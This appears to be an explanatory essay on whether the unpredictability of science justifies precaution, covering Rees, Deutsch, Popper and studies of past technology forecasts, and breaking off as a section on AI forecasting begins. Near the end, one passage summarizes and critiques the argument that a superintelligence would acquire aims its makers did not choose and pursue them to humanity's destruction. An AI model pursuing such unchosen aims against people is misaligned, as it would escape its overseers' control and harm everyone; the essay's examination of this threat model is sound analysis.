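# Does the Unpredictability of Science and Technology Justify Precaution?

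## Two opposite arguments from unpredictable science

Nobody can predict what science will discover, and people who think about catastrophes disagree over what follows from that. Some argue that if an unforeseen invention could ruin a civilization, people should protect themselves before they know what it is. The astronomer Martin Rees is a prominent writer on this side. Others reply that ignorance of future science also undermines confident forecasts of disaster, since cures are as hard to foresee as threats. The physicist David Deutsch argues this way, building on the philosopher Karl Popper's case that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Much of the debate concerns the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against a serious threat before the science is settled.

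Writers on the subject often return to an episode from September 1933. On the 11th, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, spoke in Leicester about the transmutation of atoms. Physicists had recently learned to break up light nuclei by firing fast protons at them, and some people hoped for a new source of power. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account of the meeting in the journal *Nature*, reports that Rutherford called these hopes "the merest moonshine". *The Times* had reported the speech on the 12th. In its report, as reproduced on the website Today in Science History, Rutherford also calls the energy from breaking atoms "a very poor kind of thing".

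Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist newly arrived in London from Germany, read about the speech in the newspaper. While crossing a street near Russell Square, he realized that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the process could sustain itself. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this to the same day, 12 September, though Szilard remembered the date only roughly. One split nucleus would lead to two, then four, then eight, and after eighty rounds to about a million billion billion. The first such chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942.

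Rutherford was less foolish than he seems in the story. He was right that proton beams consume far more energy than they release. He also knew how much energy the nucleus held, and according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* he feared its release before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. But he did not know that uranium nuclei split when they absorb a neutron, and release more neutrons as they do. Neither did Szilard. He had the right idea five years before others stumbled on fission at the end of 1938, but he could not name the element that would make it work, and wrongly suspected beryllium. This is unpredictability of content, meaning that no one can state a discovery before someone has made it. It is compatible with forecasting a trend, such as population growth, or a physical limit, such as the speed of light.

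### Rees's reasoning and his odds

In a Harvard lecture, *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) said that trends beyond 2050 "should make us even more anxious". He offered only a tentative word about them, because scientists have "a rotten record as forecasters". His examples included Rutherford and one of Rees's predecessors as Astronomer Royal, who called space travel "utter bilge" as late as the 1950s.

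A decade earlier, in *Science in a Complex World*, Rees had explained that such forecasts go wrong because forecasters extrapolate from what they already have. A popular science magazine of the 1920s drew future aeroplanes with wings stacked like Venetian blinds, on the theory that if two wings were better than one, many would be better still. Rees argued that the biggest innovations are the least predictable because they are new in kind. He thought some trends were predictable, however, and was confident that the world would be warmer and more crowded later this century.

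A poor forecasting record could equally be a reason to dismiss warnings, so Rees needs a further argument for anxiety, which he gives later in the 2014 lecture. Natural hazards such as asteroids pose the same annual risk today as they did to the Neanderthals, so we can infer something about that risk from our long history of survival. People have lived with human-made dangers only briefly, so their survival so far is weak evidence of safety. Rees concludes that "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable", and that nobody has grounds for assuming that threats worse than those on the present "risk register" are improbable.

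In a 2003 book, published as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States, Rees also put the odds that today's civilization would last until 2100 at "no better than fifty–fifty" (quoted in Goodreads' *Our Final Hour Quotes*). Some people add "without a serious setback" to the quotation, which is a fair gloss but not part of the original sentence. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees explained that he saw a 50 percent chance of a setback "as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war", but thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He also told Brian Braiker of *Newsweek* that "we won't be wiped out."

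Reporting these odds as odds of extinction is a worse distortion. The science site io9 reported that Rees gave humanity about a 50 percent chance of surviving until the next century. In the same article, Rees said that his odds were about the same as before and that he feared something that would "significantly set back civilization". An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be the kind of setback Rees had in mind, but it might not be an existential catastrophe.

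The number is also a poor measure of how much Rees fears the unforeseen. He told Braiker that he would make the same sort of assessment from the nuclear threat alone. Unforeseen inventions come on top of it, as dangers that "may be even more intractable". (On one of the dangers he could name, a biological disaster, he also offered a public bet, which the psychologist Steven Pinker took up.)

### The argument for danger

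Set out in steps, the reasoning of Rees and those who share his worry goes like this:

1. Nobody can state a discovery before someone makes it.
2. Some future discoveries may do irreversible harm, meaning harm that nobody can undo at any acceptable cost.
3. People cannot prepare for a danger that they cannot name.
4. So an assessment that covers only the known risks leaves a danger out.
5. So precaution is due, beyond whatever the known risks call for.

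Rees (2009) supports the opening premise in *What the future looks like* by pointing again to nuclear physics, whose impact not even the best scientists predicted. He bases the premise about irreversible harm on the scale of what new technology can do. In *Times Higher Education* in 2003, he wrote that misuse or accident in the next few generations could foreclose life's "human and posthuman future". The premise about irreversible harm contains the word "may" because the argument requires only that such a discovery is possible, however likely or unlikely it is.

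The third premise is specifically about preparation, such as stockpiling a vaccine or deflecting an asteroid. In the *Newsweek* interview, Rees likened describing the threats of the coming century to trying to describe today's world in 1900. A person in 1900 could not have drafted a treaty on nuclear weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Existential Risks* that some of the gravest threats "have gone almost unrecognized", which is a reason to accept the fourth step even for dangers that somebody has already imagined.

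Rees asks for less precaution than his tone might suggest. In the 2004 lecture, he supported the precautionary principle for experiments that create conditions without precedent in nature, could release a dangerous pathogen, or carry some small chance of a global catastrophe. He rejected a ban on all risky research because he thought it would paralyse science and deny everyone its benefits.

### The argument against confident pessimism

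The opposing argument starts from the same ignorance:

1. A forecast that technology will bring catastrophe requires knowledge of what people will discover and of how they will respond.
2. Nobody has that knowledge.
3. Remedies are as unforeseeable as threats.
4. So nobody is entitled to be confident that catastrophe is coming.
5. And precaution, if it slows research, may block the remedies.

Crispin Tickell, a British diplomat and environmentalist, gave an informal version in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003), his review of Rees's book. He doubted the fifty-fifty odds because he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense, "at least once the problems are recognised". A defender of the argument for danger will answer that an unforeseen threat may do its damage before anyone recognises it. Defenders of the opposing argument will say that the knowledge to cope with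 the threat may already exist by then, discovered for some other purpose.

Research has useful results that the researchers never intended. In the 2004 lecture, Rees noted that the inventors of the laser did not foresee its early use in eye surgery, and that the physicist who discovered X-rays was not looking for a way to see through flesh. He was answering Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had proposed that researchers give up the dangerous lines of science and continue the rest. Rees objected that this cannot work when most discoveries serve both good and ill and nobody can tell the uses in advance. He made the same objection to slowing down selected fields when he spoke to *Newsweek*, using Rutherford as his example. Rees has therefore used the moonshine story both to introduce a warning about the decades after 2050 and to argue against holding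 science back.

Unpredictability can support both arguments because they contradict each other less than they seem to. A person can accept both that a list of known risks may leave out a real danger and that nobody is justified in being confident of catastrophe. The arguments conflict at the last step, where one side calls for precaution and the other warns that precaution may do harm.

If the opposing argument excludes only confident predictions, it does not rule out Rees's fifty-fifty odds of catastrophe, which are hardly a confident prediction. Deutsch goes further and denies that probabilities apply to the future of knowledge at all, which would rule out reassuring numbers as well as alarming ones. The economist Tyler Cowen also calls for a "radical agnosticism" about where a transforming technology leads.

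### Five terms and one wet cellar

To test either argument, we have to distinguish several kinds of ignorance that people lump together as "risk" and "uncertainty" in everyday speech. Suppose a homeowner worries about water in her cellar.

In the strict sense, she faces **risk** when she knows the possible outcomes and has well-founded probabilities for them. According to centuries of town records, the river reaches her street about one year in fifty, so her risk of a river flood is about 2 percent a year.

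**Knightian uncertainty**, named after the economist Frank Knight, is a state in which someone knows the possible outcomes but has no well-founded probabilities for them. Suppose a builder is about to pave the field uphill from a woman's house. Rain will run off the paved field, and her cellar will either flood or stay dry. Nobody has paved a field like this above a street like hers, so she has no records from which to estimate the probability of a flood.

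**Unawareness** is a state in which some possible outcomes have not occurred to a person at all. Suppose a forgotten well under a homeowner's cellar will overflow next winter. She has never thought of this, so she assigns it no probability, not even a low one.

**Credence** is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability. If she had to bet on the paving, the homeowner might settle on 10 percent. She can hold a credence without records to support it, though people disagree about how far to rely on such a number. She can even assign one to the catch-all hypothesis that "something not on my list" will flood the cellar.

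**Expected value** is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a flood costs £20,000, the river costs her 0.02 × £20,000 = £400 a year on average, so a barrier that reliably keeps the river out is worth buying at £300 a year. With her credence of 10 percent, the paving adds an expected cost of £2,000. She cannot even begin this calculation for the well. A catch-all does not help much, because it does not specify the damage or what she could buy to protect against it.

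Rees's 2014 lecture contains an example of each kind of ignorance. He treats asteroids as a risk, multiplies probability by consequences as an insurer would, and concludes that reducing the danger is worth a billion dollars a year. He also discusses the fear that particle accelerators might convert the Earth into "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter. This outcome can be named, but he says that at the frontiers of physics "we can't really assign a probability". The threats missing from his risk register are cases of unawareness, and the argument for danger depends on these.

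### Believing, acting and proving

People who argue about precaution often confuse three questions: what to believe about future dangers, what to do about them, and who must prove what before research goes ahead.

Szilard's chain reaction shows that it can make sense to prepare for something you don't expect to happen. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, recounts how the physicist Enrico Fermi called the chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10 percent, and Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote. The two men need not have disagreed about the evidence. A 10 percent chance makes an atomic bomb unlikely, but it is still a good reason to prepare for one. Rees draws the same distinction with Russian roulette. A player with one bullet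 in six chambers will probably live, but he would still be an idiot to play for a hundred pounds.

Someone may also believe that a disaster is likely and still oppose a particular ban because it would not work. Rees himself doubts that any government could enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide, just as governments have failed to enforce drug laws.

The burden of proof determines whether research may go ahead until someone shows that it is dangerous, or must wait until someone shows that it is safe. Rees suggests that before physicists run an experiment that might threaten the whole Earth, the public might properly demand assurance that the chance of disaster is below one in a billion, or even one in a trillion. That puts the burden on the physicists, and Rees admits that he would feel uncomfortable giving a congressional committee such an assurance. When dangers are unforeseen, the choice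 of rule can settle the outcome by itself, because neither an inventor nor a regulator can prove whether a harm that nobody has thought of exists.

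## Whether future knowledge can be predicted

The argument for danger and the argument against confident pessimism both rest on the premise that nobody can state a discovery before someone makes it. Karl Popper, the best-known defender of this premise, was criticizing Marxism rather than writing about dangerous inventions. More broadly, he opposed what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a social scientist can predict its course. He had worked out the main arguments of *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935, but by his own account they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In a 1957 preface, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, he wrote that he could now refute it "for strictly logical reasons".

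### Popper's argument

The refutation has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

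The argument depends almost entirely on the second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He accepted that this was not a proof and referred to a longer argument, which he eventually published in *The Open Universe* in 1982. There he concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

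Suppose a computer will print the solution to a problem at six this evening, and at noon its owner asks it to predict what it will print. The computer can run the whole calculation, but that takes until six, when the answer is no longer a prediction. If it instead finds a shortcut and has the answer at one, it has solved the problem at one, and the owner was wrong to think the solution would come in the evening. Popper applied the same reasoning to groups of predictors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

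### How much the argument excludes

This does not rule out a second, faster computer predicting the first. A mathematics teacher can say in September what her pupils will know by June. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method that three researchers at MIT announced in 1977 as RSA. GCHQ kept his work secret, so for four years its staff could have described a major discovery that academic cryptographers had not yet made.

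In both cases the predictor already has the knowledge, but humanity as a whole has no such teacher. A being that knew our future science could help us forecast it only by telling us about it, and then we would have the science now. Simulating all the world's scientists on a very fast machine would not help either. Forecasters can simulate a storm without producing one, but a simulated mathematician who proves a theorem has proved it. Human affairs are also hard to forecast because people react to forecasts. A blogger on The Underground Thomist points out that predicting changes the system under study, so human behaviour could be fully determined and still be unpredictable.

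*Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire, raises the more damaging objection that the second step is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later but do not know now, so by definition nobody knows it now. The article compares him to a professor who tells his class that they will miss some of the exam questions because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not prove that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's logic does not prove that people will later learn anything they do not know now.

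The critic would bet on surprises anyway, because the past has been so full of them. So would Rees and Deutsch, and the objection therefore does little harm to either of the arguments about catastrophe. It does change what kind of support their shared premise has. Logic supplies only the "if", and the expectation that science will go on surprising us comes from its record so far. (Popper could not have welcomed this, since he denied that science ever reasons from past instances to future ones.)

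Predictions also vary in how detailed they are. Early in the twentieth century some people foresaw television without any idea how to build a set, and Szilard described a chain reaction without knowing which element would sustain one. The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher explains such cases with a general principle that forecasters can make a prediction more secure by making it less detailed. Someone who guesses that a tree is 25 feet tall may well be wrong. She is safer saying 25 feet give or take ten, and she can be certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards tall. "Some future invention will be dangerous" is almost certainly right for the same reason, but it is too vague to help anyone decide what to stockpile.

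Popper's third step does not fully follow from the first two. New knowledge may influence history strongly without influencing all of it. For instance, there can be no more thirty-year-olds in 2050 than babies born in 2020, whatever anyone discovers in the meantime. Popper granted the general point. He thought economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions, and he claimed to have ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge might affect it.

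The Mises Wire critic adds that even if nobody can foresee all the important developments in history, as Popper argues, a Marxist might still know that capitalism is doomed. Popper could reply that a future discovery might save capitalism, so the Marxist would have to know that nobody will make it. But if capitalism would collapse whatever people discovered, the Marxist would not need to know what they will discover. Popper's argument therefore does not rule out a long-range forecast whose outcome would be the same whatever people learned. The forecaster has to show that it would be, and Popper thought the Marxists had not.

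Popper also explained why historicists felt so sure of their predictions. Astronomers forecast eclipses centuries ahead unconditionally, and historicists assumed that most science works this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper replied that scientific predictions are usually conditional, meaning that if one thing happens, another will follow. Eclipses are an exception because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and human society is none of these. He also warned against treating trends as laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, so even a forecast of population growth is conditional.

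### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the premise in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation set in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a hub, spokes and a rim, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* (Virmajoki, 2023) quotes MacIntyre's general claim that nobody can predict an invention that consists in working out a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept.

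Concepts matter because people without them cannot ask the right questions. The ancients knew swords well, but they did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, and they would not have understood anyone who told them. Rescher thinks this is normal in science, where later discoveries lie beyond what earlier workers could have understood. In a passage on Today in Science History's *Nicholas Rescher*, he concludes that "present-day science cannot speak for future science". He makes an exception mainly for facts about the past, such as Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, which people will still know.

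The story of the wheel concerns what a thing is, but people can often say what a thing will do without knowing what it is. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have said that somebody would find a better way of moving heavy loads than dragging them, and he might even have worried about what raiders would do with it. Likewise, people can describe "a weapon that a dozen people could make and that could kill millions" without knowing any future physics. Those who fear unforeseen inventions can name many of them by their effects, but they cannot design defences against mechanisms they do not yet know.

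Another version of the argument concerns evidence instead of concepts. Virmajoki cites the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro for a similar argument. Suppose a theory implies a surprising fact that nobody yet believes. Then nobody has enough reason to believe the theory either, since it implies something they do not accept. Scientists may accept the theory once they have confirmed the fact, but by then it is too late to predict the fact.

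This is wrong as a general rule, because a theory can have plenty of support from elsewhere. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier had good reason to trust Newton's mechanics, and they knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Le Verrier later proposed a planet between Mercury and the Sun to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. No such planet exists. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody had thought of at the time, eventually explained the discrepancy. Le Verrier could predict a discovery that fitted the physics of his day, but he couldn't tell in advance which of the two discrepancies that physics could explain.

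MacIntyre drew a much broader conclusion in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972). He argued that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social life lacks, so attempts to build a science of society are bound to fail. In *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, Morrison (1972) rejected the view that no social event could have a scientific explanation. Popper's narrower claim avoids this objection because it does not rule out conditional predictions.

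### Virmajoki's case against the received view

Veli Virmajoki, a philosopher at the University of Turku, thinks his colleagues make too much of the unpredictability of science. He came to the subject by asking which research deserves support. People judge research by present knowledge, which the research may overturn. Galileo's work, for example, clashed with much of what his contemporaries accepted. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend inferred that people can recognise worthwhile research only in retrospect. If he was right, they can't identify dangerous research early either.

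Virmajoki first replies that the argument assumes science will change radically. If our present theories are solid, it is safe to judge new research by them. He does not claim that they are solid, but he points out that people who say they cannot predict the future of science cannot know that it will bring revolutions. In an earlier post on a University of Turku blog (2020), he noted a related difficulty for forecasters, who must rely on present science while supposing that later science may reach different results. This difficulty also applies to forecasts based on physical limits, such as the speed of light, which are only as reliable as present-day physics.

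He also argues that other things about future discoveries are worth knowing besides their content. For example, governments fund expensive fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion will ever be a commercial source of power. They only need to expect that the experiments are good enough to help settle the question.

Finally, Virmajoki proposes developing scenarios instead of predicting particular events. He takes a theory of how science develops and works out which futures it allows. In Thomas Kuhn's theory, for example, scientists in a field work within a paradigm, a shared model of good research, until problems it cannot solve lead to a revolution. Someone who accepts this theory cannot say which paradigm will be replaced next, but can ask what physicists would need if theirs were. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer, whose work Virmajoki discusses, want scientists to keep developing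 alternative theories so that they are not "empty-handed" in a crisis. Virmajoki adds that such a crisis may be worth preparing for even if it is improbable.

This weakens the third step of the argument for danger, which says that people cannot prepare for a danger they cannot name. They can prepare for a kind of trouble, as a hospital with spare beds is better prepared for diseases that no doctor has seen. But a spare theory is useful because physicists survive a crisis in physics and can change their minds afterwards, and people may not get that chance with the dangers that worry Rees. The scenarios also don't come with probabilities, because Virmajoki says he is studying possible futures, not likely ones. At best, his method turns some unawareness into Knightian uncertainty, and the list of scenarios may still omit the one that happens.

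### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch accepts Popper's argument and uses it to sort statements about the future into two groups. A prediction follows from a good explanation, by which he means one that people cannot easily vary while it still accounts for what it is supposed to explain. A prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet. (Popper used the word more neutrally, for any forecast without an "if", so astronomers prophesy eclipses in his sense but not in Deutsch's.)

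Deutsch explained the difference to the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, by imagining someone in 1900 trying to forecast the world's future energy supply. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could yield useful power, so the forecast would have left out nuclear energy. If the forecaster had learned by magic that nuclear power was coming, he might have concluded that people would burn much less coal and oil after 1950, and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. He would still have been wrong, because he could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

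A discovery's effects depend partly on what else people come to think, including about morals and politics, so foreseeing the discovery is not enough to predict them. The philosopher Charles Taylor (1972) argued in *A Response to MacIntyre* that many human events are unpredictable because they consist partly of how people interpret themselves. In the example, a forecaster in 1900 would have needed to foresee both the reactor and how the environmentalists would see themselves.

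Deutsch admires a prediction in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written around 1870, when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne reasoned that icebergs come from glaciers, that glaciers form on land, and that the far south has more icebergs than the far north, so there had to be a continent there. He relied on an explanation of where icebergs come from, since he had no earlier polar continents from which to extrapolate.

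Even a good prediction, such as where Mars will be in a thousand years, holds only if people do not interfere. Deutsch grants that nobody can be certain which parts of the future will be affected by human knowledge, but he distinguishes between them. People would have to change their circumstances enormously before they could move a planet, but they are already changing the atmosphere.

Deutsch's distinction is hard to maintain. When Walker raised a passage in Deutsch's book about humans defeating ageing within the next few lifetimes, Deutsch replied that if he had promised a solution by some date, he had prophesied and was wrong to do so. He defended only the weaker claim that no known law limits the human lifespan.

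Deutsch also applies the distinction to probabilities. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in noah's *The Unknowable Future*, he writes that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events. So he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's attempt to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe this century. He makes an exception for asteroids from the asteroid belt, because astronomers understand how they move and can calculate the chance that one will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. He thinks nobody can estimate that probability for objects from the Oort cloud, a distant shell of comets around the solar system, or from elsewhere in the galaxy.

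These examples run together two reasons for doubting a probability. Human knowledge has no influence on how often comets leave the Oort cloud. If we lack a number there, we lack it for want of data, and astronomers do in fact make rough estimates from craters and from the comets they have observed. Rees's argument from our long survival of natural hazards also helps. (Deutsch, who follows Popper in rejecting induction, would not accept that argument as it stands.)

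Asteroid impacts also depend on human knowledge, since people may learn to deflect asteroids. The calculated probability is therefore the probability of an impact if nobody intervenes. It is still useful, because we can use it to work out how much a means of deflection would be worth. The case against giving probabilities is much stronger for engineered diseases or new weapons, because people's discoveries create the danger as well as the defence, and nobody can say what would happen if people learned nothing.

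### When the outcome is easier to call than the path

When a chess grandmaster plays a beginner, any onlooker can be almost certain who will win, even though nobody can predict the grandmaster's moves. Anyone who could reliably predict her next move would play as well as she does. Her move is like the wheel in MacIntyre's example, because predicting it requires having already found it.

Claims of this form are older than computers. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik theorist, held that social science can predict as well as natural science can. According to Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), Bukharin added that Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not its date, because they did not know its speed. That made the theory hard to refute, since if a predicted collapse had not happened, Marxists could say it was still to come.

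Some forecasts of this kind have come true. Deutsch told Walker how much he admired a book in which the dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted that the Soviet Union would not survive until 1984. Amalrik gave reasons why the system could not last, and it fell in 1991, though he had expected a war with China to bring it down. He may have been right about the collapse despite being wrong about its cause because the weakness he saw was real and many different shocks could have exposed it. But he may also have made a lucky guess, and we cannot tell which from a single case.

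Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a claim of this form about AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI that outdoes humans at nearly every mental task) using anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They do not claim to know when or how this would happen. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it, just as a person playing a far stronger chess program can expect to lose without knowing how.

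In chess, though, the confidence comes from a tested theory of the outcome. Arpad Elo's rating system uses the difference between two players' ratings to calculate an expected score, counting a draw as half a point. A player with a lead of *d* points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is about 0.91 for a lead of 400 points and 0.99 for a lead of 800. Anyone can check the formula against the many games on record.

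In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, the philosopher of social science Simon Lohse (2024) discusses another process that reaches a predictable outcome through irregular steps. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined two types of household scattered at random over a grid, each content unless more than, say, 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other type. Discontented households move. Separate neighbourhoods form again and again, although no household wanted that much separation. No formula gives the pattern, so researchers have to run the model step by step. Lohse counts this as genuine prediction because a computer can finish before a real town does. But the researchers know every rule the households follow and can run the model as often as they like.

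No comparable record exists for superintelligence, and nobody knows what rules it would follow. The chess comparison also supports only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. It suggests that humans would lose a contest with a much more capable opponent, but not that there would be a contest. The rules of chess set a chess program's aim, whereas a superintelligence's aims are the main thing in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that training gives an AI aims its makers did not choose, and that almost any such aims, pursued with enough power, would leave no room for people. Whether the outcome is easy to predict depends on that argument, and the rule that outcomes are easier to predict than paths does not strengthen it.

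They can answer that it is unfair to demand a tested theory, because the decisive test would kill the people who ran it. That is a good reason to take precautions without a test, but it does not justify being as certain of the result as one is in chess. Popper's argument, however, does not apply to their claim, because the claim is conditional on current techniques and so assumes that people have not learned how to control what they build. Anyone who replies that people will have learned this by then is predicting future knowledge.

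Although Rescher doubts that discoveries can be foreseen, he is confident that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does. He thinks nobody can say how. This is also a prediction about an outcome, and centuries of progress support it. It does not favour either side in the debate over catastrophe, since better control over nature would help people who want to do harm as well as people who want to do good.

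Because no one can state a discovery before it is made, reassuring forecasts are as hard to justify as alarming ones. A person would have to know what people will invent, and whether defences will come in time, to be sure either that some unknown invention will destroy civilization or that none ever will. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson declared that scientists had found all the more important fundamental laws, and that the chance of new discoveries replacing them was "exceedingly remote". Quantum theory and relativity followed within about a decade. Anyone who says that we already know all the serious dangers needs similar confidence that little of importance remains to be discovered.

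The same standard applies to Deutsch's own hopes. He thinks only the rapid growth of knowledge can rescue a civilization, and he may have a good explanation of why knowledge protects people. But that explanation would only justify saying that the right discovery would save them, not that somebody will make it in time.

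## How forecasts of technology and of disaster have turned out

Several researchers have gone back and graded old forecasts. Their records give evidence of how often science surprises people, which Popper's argument cannot show.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his Hudson Institute colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2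 or lower.

About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The experts gave some of their best marks to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives. The test was fairly strict, since a forecast could fail because one judge answered "not yet", even if the seven others had rated it 2.

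Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. They also printed a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83 percent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that. This counts against a charitable reading considered by Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that they meant only that most of the main-list innovations had a good chance. Muehlhauser (2016) concludes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that they were hugely overconfident.

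Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, against fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to sustained trends in computing that forecasters could already see in 1967. But trends were visible in other fields too. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) points out that anyone who had projected the recent pace of change in transport, new materials and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and that electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little. A trend is a good guide while it lasts, but in 1967 it was hard to know that computers would keep improving for decades and that airliners would not keep getting faster.

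### Larger samples

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a bigger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which took forecasts from sixteen reports by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead, and most were for more than twenty. Mullins's team could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

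By this standard 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent. For technology, 47 of 128 did, or 37 percent. Mullins left 12 extreme cases out of her statistical analysis, and 236 of the remaining 423 forecasts described something that eventually happened, so 84 forecasts were right about the development but wrong about the date. A warning that is right about a danger but wrong about the date by ten years may still be useful to someone deciding whether to prepare.

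Forecasters who projected measured trends did best and were right 48 percent of the time. Panels of experts were right 16 percent of the time, below the 21 percent that Mullins calculated for random guessing. She nevertheless concludes that every method beats guessing, although she tested only whether each method did significantly worse. The experts' shortfall was small enough to be bad luck, but that does not show that they did better than guessing. Nearly all of their forecasts also came from a single 1964 report by the research organisation RAND, so the result may reflect that panel more than experts in general.

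Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, also finds the 21 percent baseline unconvincing and doubts that anyone can learn much from such exercises. Few of the old forecasters said how confident they were or expected anyone to check their forecasts. Many of the forecasts were also vague. In 1964, the RAND panel predicted reliable weather forecasts by 1988 without saying what would count as reliable. It also expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. Because the bazooka dates from 1942, Mullins's researchers assumed they had misunderstood this forecast.

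Forecasts of measured quantities are easier to score, and some were very accurate. For the year 2000, a 1980 forecast put the world's population at 6.35 billion, and a 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million. Both were about 3 percent too high.

A third study looked at science fiction writers instead of professional forecasters. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it, and he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research searched their nonfiction for predictions about technology and its effects. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked thirty years ahead or more. Excluding ambiguous cases, 44 percent of Asimov's predictions were right, 47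 percent of Clarke's and 32 percent of Heinlein's. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the hardest predictions than on the rest, but Heinlein got one right and sixteen wrong.

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on the screens of their telephones, but he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks this record is respectable for writers who were mostly making offhand guesses. The programmer Dan Luu disagrees. He scored futurists from a Wikipedia list, to avoid selecting famous successes, and thinks the record is "overall quite bad", according to *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two disagree partly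 because, as Karnofsky admits, nobody has a clear standard for how many predictions a sensible person should get right.

These studies suggest that the future of technology is partly predictable. Detailed predictions of what will exist in thirty years seem to be right a third to a half of the time. That is too often to be luck if the predictions are at all specific, but far too rarely for anyone to rely on a particular one.

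### AI as the latest test

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that avoided several of these faults. It asked 169 people to give probabilities in answer to precise questions. Some were experts on the dangers being forecast, and others were "superforecasters", people who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

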